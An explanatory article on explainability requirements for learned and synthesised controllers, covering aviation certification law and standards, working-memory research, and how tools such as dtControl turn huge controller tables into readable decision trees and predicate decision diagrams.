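# Explainability requirements for learned controllers: what certification and law demand, and what formal representations can supply

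## Controllers, how they are produced, and who has to approve them

A controller is the part of a system that chooses the next action from the system's current state. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off. Other controllers keep a car at a distance from the car ahead, or steer a drone. Engineers can write a controller by hand, but a computer can also calculate one from a model of the system or learn one by trial and error. A controller produced this way is often a neural network or a table with up to millions of rows, and no engineer can read either. But a controller in an aircraft or a car needs the approval of people who did not build it, and some of them want to know how it chooses its actions. Explainability requirements are the demands for this explanation, whether they come from these people or from the laws and standards behind them.

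### An eight-row example

A hypothetical controller operates a car that is following another car. The state, meaning all the information the controller has about the situation, consists of two variables: the gap to the car ahead, from 1 (very close) to 4 (far), and the car's own speed, low or high. The controller can either brake or hold. It brakes if the gap is 1, or if the gap is 2 and the speed is high; otherwise it holds. The following table lists the action for each state.

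| Gap | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | brake |
| 1 | high | brake |
| 2 | low | hold |
| 2 | high | brake |
| 3 | low | hold |
| 3 | high | hold |
| 4 | low | hold |
| 4 | high | hold |

The one-sentence rule and the table represent the same controller, and a reader can check one against the other in under a minute. Researchers also call a controller a policy or a strategy.

### Writing, synthesising and learning a controller

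An engineer who writes a controller by hand thinks through the situations, states a rule and tests it. This is easy for the braking car. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff et al., 2025) lists what makes it hard for real systems: they run several processes at once, mix continuous motion with discrete switching, face uncertain surroundings and keep growing. Safety-critical systems must also meet many specifications together. Engineers make mistakes when they write controllers for such systems by hand.

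In controller synthesis, an engineer supplies a model of how the system moves and a specification of what it must achieve, and an algorithm computes a controller that provably meets the specification in that model. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that braking never lets the gap shrink, that holding at low speed can shrink it by 1, and that holding at high speed can shrink it by up to 2. The specification is that the gap never reaches 0. The algorithm removes every action that could lead to gap 0 in the worst case, so it removes holding at gap 1 for both speeds and at gap 2 for high speed. One pass is enough here, but if a state had lost both its actions, the algorithm would have marked that state as unsafe too, removed the actions elsewhere that could lead to it, and repeated this until nothing changed.

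This leaves a permissive controller, one that allows several actions in some states. It requires braking in three states and allows either action in the other five. Chakraborty and colleagues define a policy as an assignment of a set of actions to each state, and the policy is deterministic if every set has exactly one member. The braking car's permissive controller contains 2⁵ = 32 deterministic ones, and the eight-row table is the one that chooses "hold" wherever that is allowed. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) calls such an object a "multi-strategy" and counts it as sound if every strategy that keeps to it satisfies the specification. The aim is to allow as much as possible while keeping the controller sound. Allowing "hold" at gap 2 and high speed would make it unsound, because a car that held there could crash.

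Somebody still has to pick one action per state before the car can drive. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) mentions two usual ways: take the action that uses the least energy, or repeat the previous action as long as the controller allows it. The choice also affects how short a description of the controller can be.

The worst-case model treats the surroundings as an opponent. Where engineers know how likely different outcomes are, they can instead use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In an MDP for the invented car, holding at gap 2 and high speed might leave the gap unchanged with probability 0.6, shrink it to 1 with probability 0.3 and cause a collision with probability 0.1. The specification can then be a numerical limit, such as a collision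 probability below one in a thousand per trip, and the algorithm searches for a controller that meets it.

Temperatures and distances vary continuously, so many synthesis tools first divide each range into a finite number of steps, solve the finite problem, and map the answer back to the original system. According to Ashok and colleagues, tools such as SCOTS and Uppaal Stratego then output a huge list of state-action pairs. The list comes with a proof, but the proof applies to the real system only insofar as the model is accurate. If the car ahead can brake hard enough to shrink the gap by 3, the controller in the invented example crashes from gap 3 at high speed, even though the proof contains no mistake.

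Reinforcement learning produces a controller without the proof, and it can also work without an explicit model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), describes an agent that acts in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions, while a program adjusts the agent's parameters from this trial and error. For the braking car, the designer might subtract 1 point for every use of the brake and 1,000 for a collision. One simple method estimates the points still to come for each action in each state, corrects the estimate after every attempt, and finally picks the action with the best estimate in each state. Eight states and two actions need sixteen estimates. The result depends on the rewards and on which situations came up in training. If the car rarely met gap 1 at high speed, the learned action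 there may be close to arbitrary.

### Why the results are unreadable

The number of possible states is the number of values each variable can take, multiplied together. Four gaps times two speeds make eight. Ten variables with ten values each make 10¹⁰, or ten billion rows, which would take about 317 years to read at one row per second, nonstop. An eleventh such variable would make the table ten times longer. Real tables are often smaller than the product because many combinations never occur, but even a temperature controller for a ten-room building had 52,488 state-action pairs in the work of Ashok and colleagues. An engineer can look up what the system does in any state in such a table and still have no idea what the overall rule is.

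A neural network avoids the table by calculating each action when the system needs it. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple function (setting negative values to zero, for example). The last layer produces one score per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,994 adjustable numbers, and it returns an action for each of the ten billion states.

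The drawback is that nobody can point to the rule in the network. No single weight represents the test "is the gap at most 2?", and if the network has learned anything like it, the effect is spread over thousands of multiplications. The network also gives no reason for any individual answer. EASA describes this as the "black box" concern that the complexity and nature of learned models make them opaque, and so harder to verify than rule-based software. Conventional development also breaks a system's requirements down into requirements for its parts, until each piece of code answers to one of them. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that the behaviour of a system that learns from data may be difficult to describe fully in this way.

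### Who examines a controller

Six kinds of people regularly have reason to examine a controller, and they ask different questions. The questions below are invented examples about the braking car.

| Who | When | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | before use | In which states does the car brake, and is any of them a mistake? |
| Maintainer | between trips | The new sensor measures the gap more coarsely. Which actions does that change? |
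| Certifier | before approval, and again after changes | What shows that the gap never reaches 0, and on what assumptions about other cars? |
| Operator | while driving | Why is the car braking now? |
| Accident investigator | after a crash | Which gap and speed did the controller receive, and what did it do with them? |
| Court | months or years later | Did the manufacturer test enough, and who is liable? |

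EASA sorts these needs by when they arise. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and safety investigators want detailed information about the model's inner workings so they can find errors, identify where the model stops being reliable, or reconstruct an accident. Pilots and air traffic controllers want explanations that are relevant to their current task and arrive in time to use. A driver could not use a full account of the braking network that takes an hour to read, though it could be excellent evidence for an investigator.

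The certifier's needs are the best documented. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield, Booth and colleagues describe a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which grades a system from 0 to 5 separately for each of five audiences: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At the lowest level for certifiers, the manufacturer must supply a technical specification and documents on how it checked that the system was built right (verification) and was the right thing to build (validation). Higher levels may also require the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, for learning systems, the origin and composition of the training data. Most of this is evidence about the engineering, so a certifier may ask for a lot of evidence without asking to read the controller itself. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*,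 a report from a research workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) likewise want explanations for regulators to cover the development process, including whether the developers tested enough and whether their simplifications were appropriate.

Winfield and colleagues argue that investigators need a record like the one kept by an aircraft's flight data recorder. It must show the events that led up to the accident and, ideally, the system's internal decision-making beforehand. Lawyers and expert witnesses rely largely on what certifiers and investigators have found, and may add questions about the company, such as whether it holds a certificate for its quality management. Farrell and colleagues connect this need for a record to tort claims, in which an injured person seeks compensation and somebody has to trace the harm to a fault.

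Maintainers, who will have to change the controller years later, perhaps after its developers have left, get less attention than they deserve. Chakraborty and colleagues put them near the centre of the problem because an engineer who must maintain a system, adapt it and justify it to a certifier can hardly accept a controller that nobody understands. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds investors, insurers and bystanders to the list of interested parties, and concludes that the safety argument for a system should exist in several forms, each suited to its audience.

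These documents define "explainability" differently. EASA defines it as the capability to give people, including engineers and certifiers, understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe uses the word only for what non-experts can access, and uses "transparency" for the wider notion. A claim that a controller is explainable therefore means little unless we know who the explanation is for.

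### Law, certification and standards

People who say that "the rules" demand explainability may mean a law, a certification procedure or a technical standard. A law binds everyone within its scope. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in *Conformity Assessment*, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A technical standard sets out such requirements, and under the definition in *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), compliance with a standard is "not compulsory".

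Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law (EASA, 2018), defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, part or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. It distinguishes certification from a declaration, which a company makes under its own sole responsibility, and from oversight, which is the continuing check that the requirements are still met. Article 11 requires certification for the design of every aircraft, engine and propeller within the regulation's scope, and for changes to those designs. If a learned controller is part of a certified design, retraining it would presumably count as such a change, so the certifier may raise the same questions about every new version.

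EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding descriptions of how to satisfy the law. Although they are voluntary, they carry weight. EASA's page on *Acceptable Means of Compliance* explains that a company that follows them enjoys a presumption of compliance, and authorities must recognise it as complying. A company may choose another way, as a manufacturer with an unusual controller may need to, but it then has to demonstrate to the authority that its way satisfies the law.

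EASA's *Concept Paper* has less force than any of these because it is early guidance that anticipates future rules. The 2024 issue left reinforcement learning for a later update. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue that covers the technique and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The legal requirements for a controller are separate from what approval authorities ask for in practice, and both differ between sectors.

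Engineers have three ways to deal with a controller that nobody can read. They can make it readable, for instance by rewriting its table as a small tree of yes-or-no tests on gap and speed. They can leave it unreadable and use proof and testing to show that it behaves acceptably. Or they can explain individual decisions, such as why the car is braking now, to the person who must act on them.

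## The case for controllers that people can read

For about a decade, computer scientists including Jan Křetínský, Maximilian Weininger, Debraj Chakraborty and Clemens Dubslaff have argued that engineers should make the controller itself readable. Their usual method is to turn the table that a synthesis algorithm produces into a decision tree, whose branches are yes-or-no tests on the state, called predicates, and whose leaves name the actions. The braking car needs three predicates. The first tests whether the gap is at most 2, and if it is not, the car holds. The second tests whether the gap is at most 1, and if it is, the car brakes. The third applies when the gap is exactly 2, and the car brakes if its speed is high and holds if it is low.

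### Why anyone should read a controller

Readable controllers are easier to maintain. If a car gets a coarser sensor, engineers can synthesize its controller again, but if the old and new controllers are stored as huge tables, a program that lists the differences may return thousands of rows. If they are small decision trees, engineers can see that, say, a number has changed from 2 to 3.

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) holds that authorities can certify a controller only if it is explainable. This is probably too strong, since a certifier can also accept evidence about testing and development. But someone still has to argue to the certifier that the controller handles dangerous situations correctly, and this is easier if they can point to the test in the controller that handles each one.

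The legal argument is more tentative. Chakraborty and colleagues write of "legally binding explainability" for learned controllers. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) write only that explainability may become a legal requirement. Both groups cite guidelines, drafts or proposals instead of a law in force.

The best reason to read a controller is that a proof depends on the specification as well as the model, and people can leave things out of a specification. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a car that must follow another car without ever crashing into it and, as a secondary goal, keep the distance small. A synthesis tool produced a safe, permissive controller as a table of 300,000 lines, or 418 megabytes. When the researchers let their software choose any single permitted action in each state, the table shrank to a tree of three nodes. Under this tree, the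 car just slows down until it reaches its minimum speed, which is provably safe but does nothing to keep the distance small.

Anyone who reads the three nodes notices this immediately, whereas the controller would pass a check against the safety specification. An engineer who measured the average distance in a simulation would also have noticed, but a reader need not know beforehand what to measure. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) likewise finds that, across machine learning, people ask for interpretability when the formal objective does not match the real costs of using a system. Models, like specifications, can be wrong, and Kinská and colleagues expect explanation to help validate the whole modelling process. In the cruise-control case, the researchers found a bug in their model through a readable tree.

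### Two criteria for a readable controller

Chakraborty and colleagues set two criteria for an explainable representation. It should be intuitive, with "decision entities" small enough to fit in human working memory, and its formalism should be simple enough that a person can read off the decisions and relate them to real states of the system.

They do not define a decision entity, which could be one predicate, one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, or the entire tree. The choice hardly matters for the braking car, but it matters a great deal for a helicopter controller in their benchmarks. That controller's tree has 3,169 tests, so a person can easily keep one test in mind but not the whole tree.

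Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Simulatability roughly corresponds to the working-memory criterion, and decomposability to the demand that decisions relate to real states. Lipton adds that simulatability could refer either to the total size of a model or to the work needed for one output. A balanced tree with 1,023 tests uses only ten of them per state, so it is much easier to simulate by the second measure. Lipton was writing mainly about models that learn to predict labels from examples, but the definitions also apply to controllers because they too turn an input into an output.

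*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured both properties by asking people what a formula would return for a given input (simulatability) and how it would behave as one variable changed (decomposability), then counting the correct answers. No standard protocol exists for measuring them, however, and many researchers limit the model's complexity instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps decision trees simulatable by capping their depth. The cap limits the length of each path, but a tree of depth ten can still contain 1,023 tests.

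### What the working-memory experiments measured

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues give no number for the capacity of working memory. The figure goes back to *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which discusses two different abilities. The first is absolute judgment. Listeners heard a tone and had to identify it from a set of increasing size, and they managed about 2.5 bits per judgment, enough to tell apart about six tones (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). The second is immediate memory, where people could repeat about seven digits. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two results was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" and declined to conclude that a single limit explained both.

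Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, calls Miller's figure of seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues from a wide range of data that the real limit of short-term memory is three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one unit. In *How should we measure chunks?*, Gilchrist (2015) gives the example of AWOLNASAMIA, which is eleven items to most people but three to someone who recognises AWOL, NASA and MIA. The limit also varies with the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall around eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one, and say that how to measure the limit is still debated.

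None of these tasks involved reading a rule. People recalling digits can no longer see them, while someone reading a tree can look at it for as long as they like. To find the action for one state, the reader only needs to remember the state and their current position in the tree, so even 3,169 tests would not overload their memory. The limit matters when the reader has a general question, such as when the car may accelerate, because answering it requires combining many paths. It also depends on the reader, since a vehicle engineer may treat "can we still stop in time?" as one chunk, while a lawyer sees a formula with half a dozen symbols.

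The experiments therefore support keeping things small, but they do not establish a maximum number of nodes. Kinská and colleagues needed a cut-off and describe trees of at most 15 nodes as having "explainable size", which allows at most seven tests and eight leaves in a tree of yes-or-no tests. This is a sensible working figure, but they do not derive it from memory research.

### Why read the controller instead of an explanation of it

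A developer could explain a neural network by training a small tree to imitate it. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If the tree agrees with the network in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the network in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement on the output would not show that both models use the same information. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Since both correlate with race in the data, an imitation could predict nearly the same results from race and falsely suggest that the original model uses race.

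This objection does not apply to a tree that reproduces a synthesised table exactly. The software of Ashok and colleagues can export the tree as a program of nested if-else statements. Engineers can install this program in place of the table, so that the car runs the same program people read.

Rudin also argues that a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one when the data have meaningful features. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. Controllers usually have meaningful features too, such as speed and distance, so it is reasonable to hope that readable controllers can also perform well. But a small loss of accuracy matters more in a controller, which may cause a crash if it is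 wrong in one state out of 300,000. Rudin's evidence therefore does not show that a small tree can replace a safety-critical controller.

### Applying the criteria

A binary decision diagram (BDD) also consists of yes-or-no tests, but they follow a fixed order, and identical parts are stored only once. Each test usually checks one bit of a number's binary code. A computer might store the braking car's four gaps as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first test is then whether the first bit is 1. If it is, the car holds. If not, the second test is whether the second bit is 0. If it is, the car brakes. Otherwise, a third test checks the speed. The tree also has three tests, but the BDD's second test on its own separates gaps 1 and 3 from gaps 2 and 4, which means nothing to a driver.

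The problem is worse in real systems. Chakraborty and colleagues count at least five bit tests for the predicate "temp ≤ 19", but three are enough if the temperature runs from 0 to 31, because all numbers from 16 to 19 begin with the same three bits. The diagram does need five tests for "temp ≤ 18", so lowering the threshold by one degree adds two tests, though the rule is no more complicated for a person.

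| Representation | Can a person keep it in mind? | Can a person relate it to real states? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with 300,000 lines | A single line, but not the overall rule | Yes, each line gives real values |
| Bit-level BDD with hundreds of tests | No | No, the tests concern single bits |
| Neural network with 4,994 adjustable numbers | No, each action takes thousands of multiplications | Only the inputs and the final action |
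| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes, if its predicates use meaningful variables |

The lookup table is decomposable but not simulatable, and the neural network is neither. A large BDD is also neither, but the three-test BDD is simulatable without being decomposable. A person can work through it in seconds without knowing what its second test is for. It is therefore an exception to the scheme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), under which every simulatable model is also decomposable.

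A decision tree is not automatically readable either. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a small tree can be hard to understand if its variables mean nothing to the reader. For example, some controllers need to remember what has happened so far, and the software of Kinská and colleagues numbers the memory states arbitrarily. A test such as "automaton state ≤ 2" is short but has hardly any meaning, and the numbering may change the next time the software runs.

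When both criteria hold, the result can be very clear. In one planning problem, a car must reach a destination on roads where each segment carries a 50% chance of a flat tyre, and only three locations have spares. Chakraborty and colleagues represent the controller for its 48 states with 13 tests on the real variables, compared with 38 in the bit-level BDD. They can then restate it as two instructions, to pick up a spare at each of the three locations and to follow a particular route.

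### Is the smallest representation the easiest to read?

Most of this research uses size to measure readability. Chakraborty and colleagues justify this with a version of Occam's razor in which the best explanation is the smallest one possible. They add that merging repeated parts saves readers effort, much as avoiding duplicate code does for programmers. Size is also easy to measure. Small controllers are useful for another reason, which is that the devices running them may have only a few kilobytes of memory. But this benefit doesn't depend on readability, and a BDD might provide it just as well.

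Node counts can understate a decision tree's complexity because the predicates in the nodes can themselves be complex. If any predicate is allowed, every controller with two actions can be reduced to a single test, such as whether the current state is one in which the controller brakes. This tree is as small as possible but explains nothing. Comparing node counts is informative only when the trees use similar kinds of predicates.

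The cruise-control example shows how much the predicates matter. With simple tests that compare one variable with a constant, the tree that preserves all the allowed actions has 987 nodes. Ashok and colleagues reduced it to 11 with predicates based on the physics of motion. The distance after a time *t* is

d_new = d + (v_f − v_o)·t + ½·(a_f − a_o)·t²,

where *d* is the current distance, *v_f* and *v_o* are the speeds of the front car and our own car, and *a_f* and *a_o* are their accelerations. The first test assumes that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while our car accelerates for one time step and then brakes until both reach their minimum speed. If the distance would still be large enough, accelerating is safe. Another test asks the same about keeping a steady speed, and if that fails too, the car must slow down. The remaining tests deal with the minimum and maximum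 speeds. The simple tests need so many more nodes because they have to approximate a curved boundary with small steps.

Which tree is easier to read depends on the task. Someone without a calculator who wants the action for one state may prefer to follow simple comparisons through the large tree, while someone who knows the physics and wants to understand the rule will prefer the small one.

Complicated predicates do not always have such a clear meaning. An algorithm may find that a weighted sum of speed, distance and temperature splits the table neatly, though no engineer would add those quantities together. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations can make a tree harder to explain, and they let users penalise them. Under one setting, the software uses a weighted sum only if it separates the actions at least twice as well as a simple test. Kinská and colleagues also accept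 that how easy a representation is to understand depends on the complexity of its predicates as well as its size. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid links that reverse the result of whatever they point to, a standard way of shrinking their diagrams, because these links make the diagrams much harder to understand. These researchers therefore do not treat the smallest representation as the best. Size is a fair guide to which of two representations is better only when both allow the same actions and use equally familiar predicates.

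### The claims that need evidence

The case for readable controllers rests on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. One is that laws or certifiers require readability. If they do not, engineers may still want readable controllers for maintenance, but a manufacturer could satisfy the authorities with other evidence.

The case for readable controllers also assumes that a small form exists. In the benchmarks of Chakraborty and colleagues, exact decision trees range from 12 tests for a version of the FireWire protocol to 85,685 for a protocol that shares a resource between processes. A tree with 85,685 tests is no more readable than a table. In the worst case, every state needs a different action, and the tree has as many leaves as the table has rows.

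Even a small tree helps only if people understand it, and the experiments in these three papers on trees and diagrams measure the size of the representations, not how well people read them. The argument about incomplete specifications also requires readers to notice faults, which takes more than understanding the tree. The people who found the cruise-control bug had built the software and knew the physics behind the model. It would take an experiment to show whether other engineers find more faults by reading a tree than by spending the same time on tests.

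## Exact decision trees and decision diagrams

Researchers find out whether a controller has a small readable form by trying to build one. The program dtControl, which Ashok and colleagues released in 2020, converts the table that a synthesis tool produces into a decision tree that chooses the same actions. The second version, dtControl 2.0, also reads tables from PRISM and Storm, two programs that compute controllers for Markov decision processes.

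### Learning a tree from a table

The program starts with the whole table and tries every simple test. A simple test compares one variable with a constant, so a variable with *k* possible values has *k* − 1 different tests. The braking car example has four tests, three on the gap and one on the speed. The program picks the test that best separates the actions, splits the table in two, and repeats this with each part until every part contains only one action.

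To compare tests, the program needs a measure of how mixed a set of rows is. dtControl normally uses entropy:

H = −Σ p_a · log₂ p_a,

where *p_a* is the share of rows with action *a*. The entropy is 0 if all rows have the same action and 1 if two actions are equally common. The braking table has three rows with "brake" and five with "hold", so its entropy is −(3/8)·log₂(3/8) − (5/8)·log₂(5/8) ≈ 0.954.

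A test splits the rows into two parts. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023), in *Algebraically explainable controllers*, average the entropies of the two parts, weighting each by its share of the rows. For "gap at most 2", the four rows that pass contain three brakes and one hold, so their entropy is 0.811. The four rows that fail all have "hold", so their entropy is 0. The weighted average is 4/8 · 0.811 + 4/8 · 0 ≈ 0.406.

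| Test | Rows that pass | Rows that fail | Entropy after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at most 1 | 2 brake | 1 brake, 5 hold | 0.488 |
| Gap at most 2 | 3 brake, 1 hold | 4 hold | 0.406 |
| Gap at most 3 | 3 brake, 3 hold | 2 hold | 0.750 |
| Speed is high | 2 brake, 2 hold | 1 brake, 3 hold | 0.906 |

"Gap at most 2" leaves the least entropy, so it goes at the top of the tree. The branch for larger gaps needs no more tests, because the car always holds there. In the other four rows, "gap at most 1" and the speed test both leave an entropy of 0.5. If the program picks the gap test, the two rows with gap 1 form a "brake" leaf, and the speed test separates the last two rows. The finished tree has three tests and four leaves.

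No tree with only two simple tests reproduces this table, but in general the method does not guarantee the smallest tree, because it picks each test without considering the ones that follow. It ranks the speed test last, yet a tree that starts with speed also needs just three tests: at high speed the car brakes if the gap is at most 2, and at low speed if it is at most 1. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A small tree may therefore exist even when the program returns a large one.

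The measure used to choose splits also affects the size of the tree. In one comparison by Ashok and colleagues, a tree for the network protocol zeroconf had 367 nodes when built with entropy and 7,243 when built with a cruder measure that only counts the rows outside the majority in each part.

### Why the tree must match every row

People who use decision trees for prediction usually stop splitting early, because the data are noisy and a tree that fits every example tends to predict new ones badly. A synthesised table has no such noise, and the safety proof covers the table as it stands.

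Suppose the program stopped after one test and gave each part its more common action. With the test "gap at most 2", the car would brake at gap 2 and low speed, although the table has "hold" there. This tree would match seven of the eight rows, and its one mistake would only delay the car. With "gap at most 1", the tree would also match seven rows, but the car would hold at gap 2 and high speed, where it could crash. The share of matching rows is thus a poor measure of safety, so Ashok and colleagues let dtControl continue until the entropy in every leaf is 0.

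### Choosing among the allowed actions

The program has two ways to handle a permissive controller. One is to treat each set of allowed actions as a single label, which keeps every allowed action. The braking car then has two labels, "brake only" and "either action", and the tree has the same three tests as before. The number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Ten actions, for example, can form 1,023 non-empty sets.

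The other way is to keep just one action per state. The program can then stop splitting as soon as all the rows in a part share an allowed action, which Ashok and colleagues call safe early stopping. The braking car's permissive controller allows braking in all eight states, so the program stops before the first test and returns an absurd tree with a single leaf, "brake". The three-node tree for the cruise controller that only ever slows down is a larger example of the same problem.

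The method works very well in other cases, such as the ten-room building, which has heaters in only two rooms. Its permissive controller covers 26,244 states, and a tree that keeps every allowed action has 8,648 tests. Ashok and colleagues tried choosing one action per state before building the tree, which still left 2,703 tests. They then had the program choose the actions while building the tree. At each node, it counts how often each action is allowed in the remaining rows and gives each row whichever of its allowed actions has the highest count. The resulting tree has three tests. One heater runs if the second room is at 20.625 degrees or below, and the other runs if the fifth room is. The building therefore needs temperature sensors in two rooms instead of ten.

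Choosing the most frequent action can make a tree larger than necessary. Suppose a controller has three states on the left and three on the right. The left states all allow action *a*, the right states all allow *b*, and four of the six also allow *c*. The older method chooses *c* before it compares any tests, and then needs two tests. dtControl 2.0 evaluates the possible choices separately for each test, so it finds that a single test between left and right is enough. This change reduced the tree for a helicopter controller from 221 nodes to 123.

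If the specification is only about safety, the program can pick any allowed action without losing the guarantee. This is not true for specifications about reaching a goal. For example, a robot may be allowed to wait or to move on, as long as it eventually moves on. If the tree always picks "wait", the robot never arrives. Ashok and colleagues suggest solving this during synthesis, by allowing only actions that make progress towards the goal.

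### Better predicates

Engineers who need to keep all the allowed actions can try more expressive tests. If low speed counts as 0 and high speed as 1, the single test "gap − speed ≤ 1" reproduces the whole braking table. The test also has a clear meaning, since it is true exactly when holding could bring the gap to 0. Holding can shrink the gap by up to 1 at low speed and up to 2 at high speed. A program can find these coefficients from the table alone, and someone who knows the model could write the test directly.

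dtControl 2.0 lets experts do this. They can enter a formula and leave some of its numbers open, as in

d + (v_o − v_f)·c₀ > c₁,

where *d* is the distance, *v_o* and *v_f* are the speeds of our own car and the front car, *c₁* may be 0, 5 or 10, and *c₀* may be any number. The program tries all the listed values and fits the others to the data. It shows the expert at once how well each suggestion separates the actions, and the expert can rebuild any part of a finished tree with different tests. Experts can also give their own predicates strict priority, so that the program uses automatic ones only where theirs fail.

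Some variables, such as a colour or the state of a protocol, have no natural order. If a program codes red as 0, blue as 1 and green as 2, no single test of the form "colour ≤ c" can separate blue from the other two. dtControl 2.0 can instead group values and send red and green down the same branch.

Expert predicates shrank the tree for the 418-megabyte cruise-control table from 987 nodes to 11 (five tests and six leaves). The BDD for this table has 1,448 nodes. The tree can be this small in large part because of the physics of the problem. Apart from special cases at the minimum and maximum speed, whenever it is safe to accelerate, it is also safe to keep the current speed or to brake, so two boundaries and a few special cases define the whole controller.

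However, people first had to work out these boundaries by hand. According to Jüngermann and colleagues, an earlier tree had 25 nodes, and reducing it to 11 took a bachelor's thesis. They automated this work with support vector machines, a learning method that finds the flat boundary separating two groups of points by the widest margin. The boundaries in the cruise controller are curved, so they added the squares and products of the variables to the table as extra columns. A flat boundary in the larger table corresponds to a curved one in the original variables.

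The first predicates that came out had up to 25 terms with long decimal coefficients, and nobody could have read them. Some of the terms involved variables that the controller does not need. To find these, the program deletes a variable and checks whether any rows that now look identical have different actions. This left nine terms. The program then removed further terms and rounded the coefficients, as long as no row ended up on the wrong side. One of the resulting tests compares

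d + 3·v_f − 5·v_o + ¼·v_f² − ¼·v_o²

with a constant. All five coefficients match the formula that people had derived by hand, and only the constant differs.

For a version of the model with 320,523 states, the finished tree has 11 nodes, compared with 869 for a tree that uses only simple tests. But the researchers developed the method mainly on this model. The tree had 37 nodes when they chose tests by ordinary entropy, and shrank to 11 only after they favoured tests that completely separate one set of actions from the rest and used complicated tests only when these were clearly better. Restricting complicated tests in this way helped in only two of the other case studies.

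The method generalises to some extent. It found a tree of the smallest possible size in ten of 28 case studies, compared with two for weighted sums. Small trees were not always readable, though. The tree for the ten-room building has 49 nodes, the minimum for a tree that keeps all the allowed actions, but some of its tests have up to 35 terms.

The smallest possible tree is not always the best one to read. The 11-node cruise tree has two leaves that forbid accelerating and allow everything else. One applies when the car is already at its maximum speed, and the other when accelerating would be dangerous. Jüngermann and colleagues prefer to keep these leaves separate because the reasons are different.

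### Binary decision diagrams

If two branches of a tree need the same further tests, the tree contains those tests twice. A BDD stores them once, with several arrows leading to them, and drops any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. Each controller has exactly one BDD for a given order of tests and encoding, so a maintainer can easily check whether two versions of a controller are identical.

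The order of the variables has a large effect on the diagram's size, and finding the best order is also a hard problem. Programs usually improve the order by sifting, which swaps neighbouring variables and keeps the orders that make the diagram smaller.

Sifting can make the bit tests in a BDD even harder to understand because it moves each bit separately, which may scatter the bits of one temperature among those of several other variables. To find out which temperatures a path covers, a reader would have to collect these bits along the path and convert them back into numbers.

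Bit coding can also waste space. In the benchmarks of Chakraborty and colleagues, the table for the controller cdrive.10 has 1,921 states, but its BDD has 6,151 tests, more than three per state.

### Predicate decision diagrams

Chakraborty and colleagues combine the readable tests of a decision tree with the shared subgraphs of a BDD. In their predicate decision diagrams (PDDs), each test is a predicate such as "gap at most 2" instead of a single bit. They build a PDD in four steps.

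The method first learns an exact decision tree and collects its predicates. Large trees use few distinct predicates. The tree for the ten-room building has 8,648 tests but only 18 distinct predicates, so each appears about 480 times on average. The method treats each predicate as a yes-or-no variable and converts the tree into a decision diagram that tests these variables in a fixed order. In the second step, it improves the order by sifting.

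The third step removes contradictions, which arise because the program has so far treated the predicates as independent, although "gap at most 1" implies "gap at most 2". Suppose the order for the braking car is "gap at most 1", then "gap at most 2", then speed. The diagram now has four tests, because "gap at most 2" appears on both sides of the first test. When the gap is at most 1, the answer to "gap at most 2" is always yes, so that test is redundant. To find such tests, the program follows each path, records the answers so far, and checks at every test whether both answers are still possible. If only one is, it removes the test from that path, which brings the braking car's diagram back to three tests.

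In the fourth step, the program merges more parts of the diagram by choosing whatever answers allow this for combinations of values that the system cannot reach. A controller's table often has no row for these combinations because they never occur, and the diagram's answers for them don't matter for the proof.

### How well the diagrams work

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 25 controllers, six permissive and 19 that allow one action per state. By geometric mean, the PDDs are 77% smaller than bit-level BDDs and 16% smaller than trees. All these figures count tests but not leaves.

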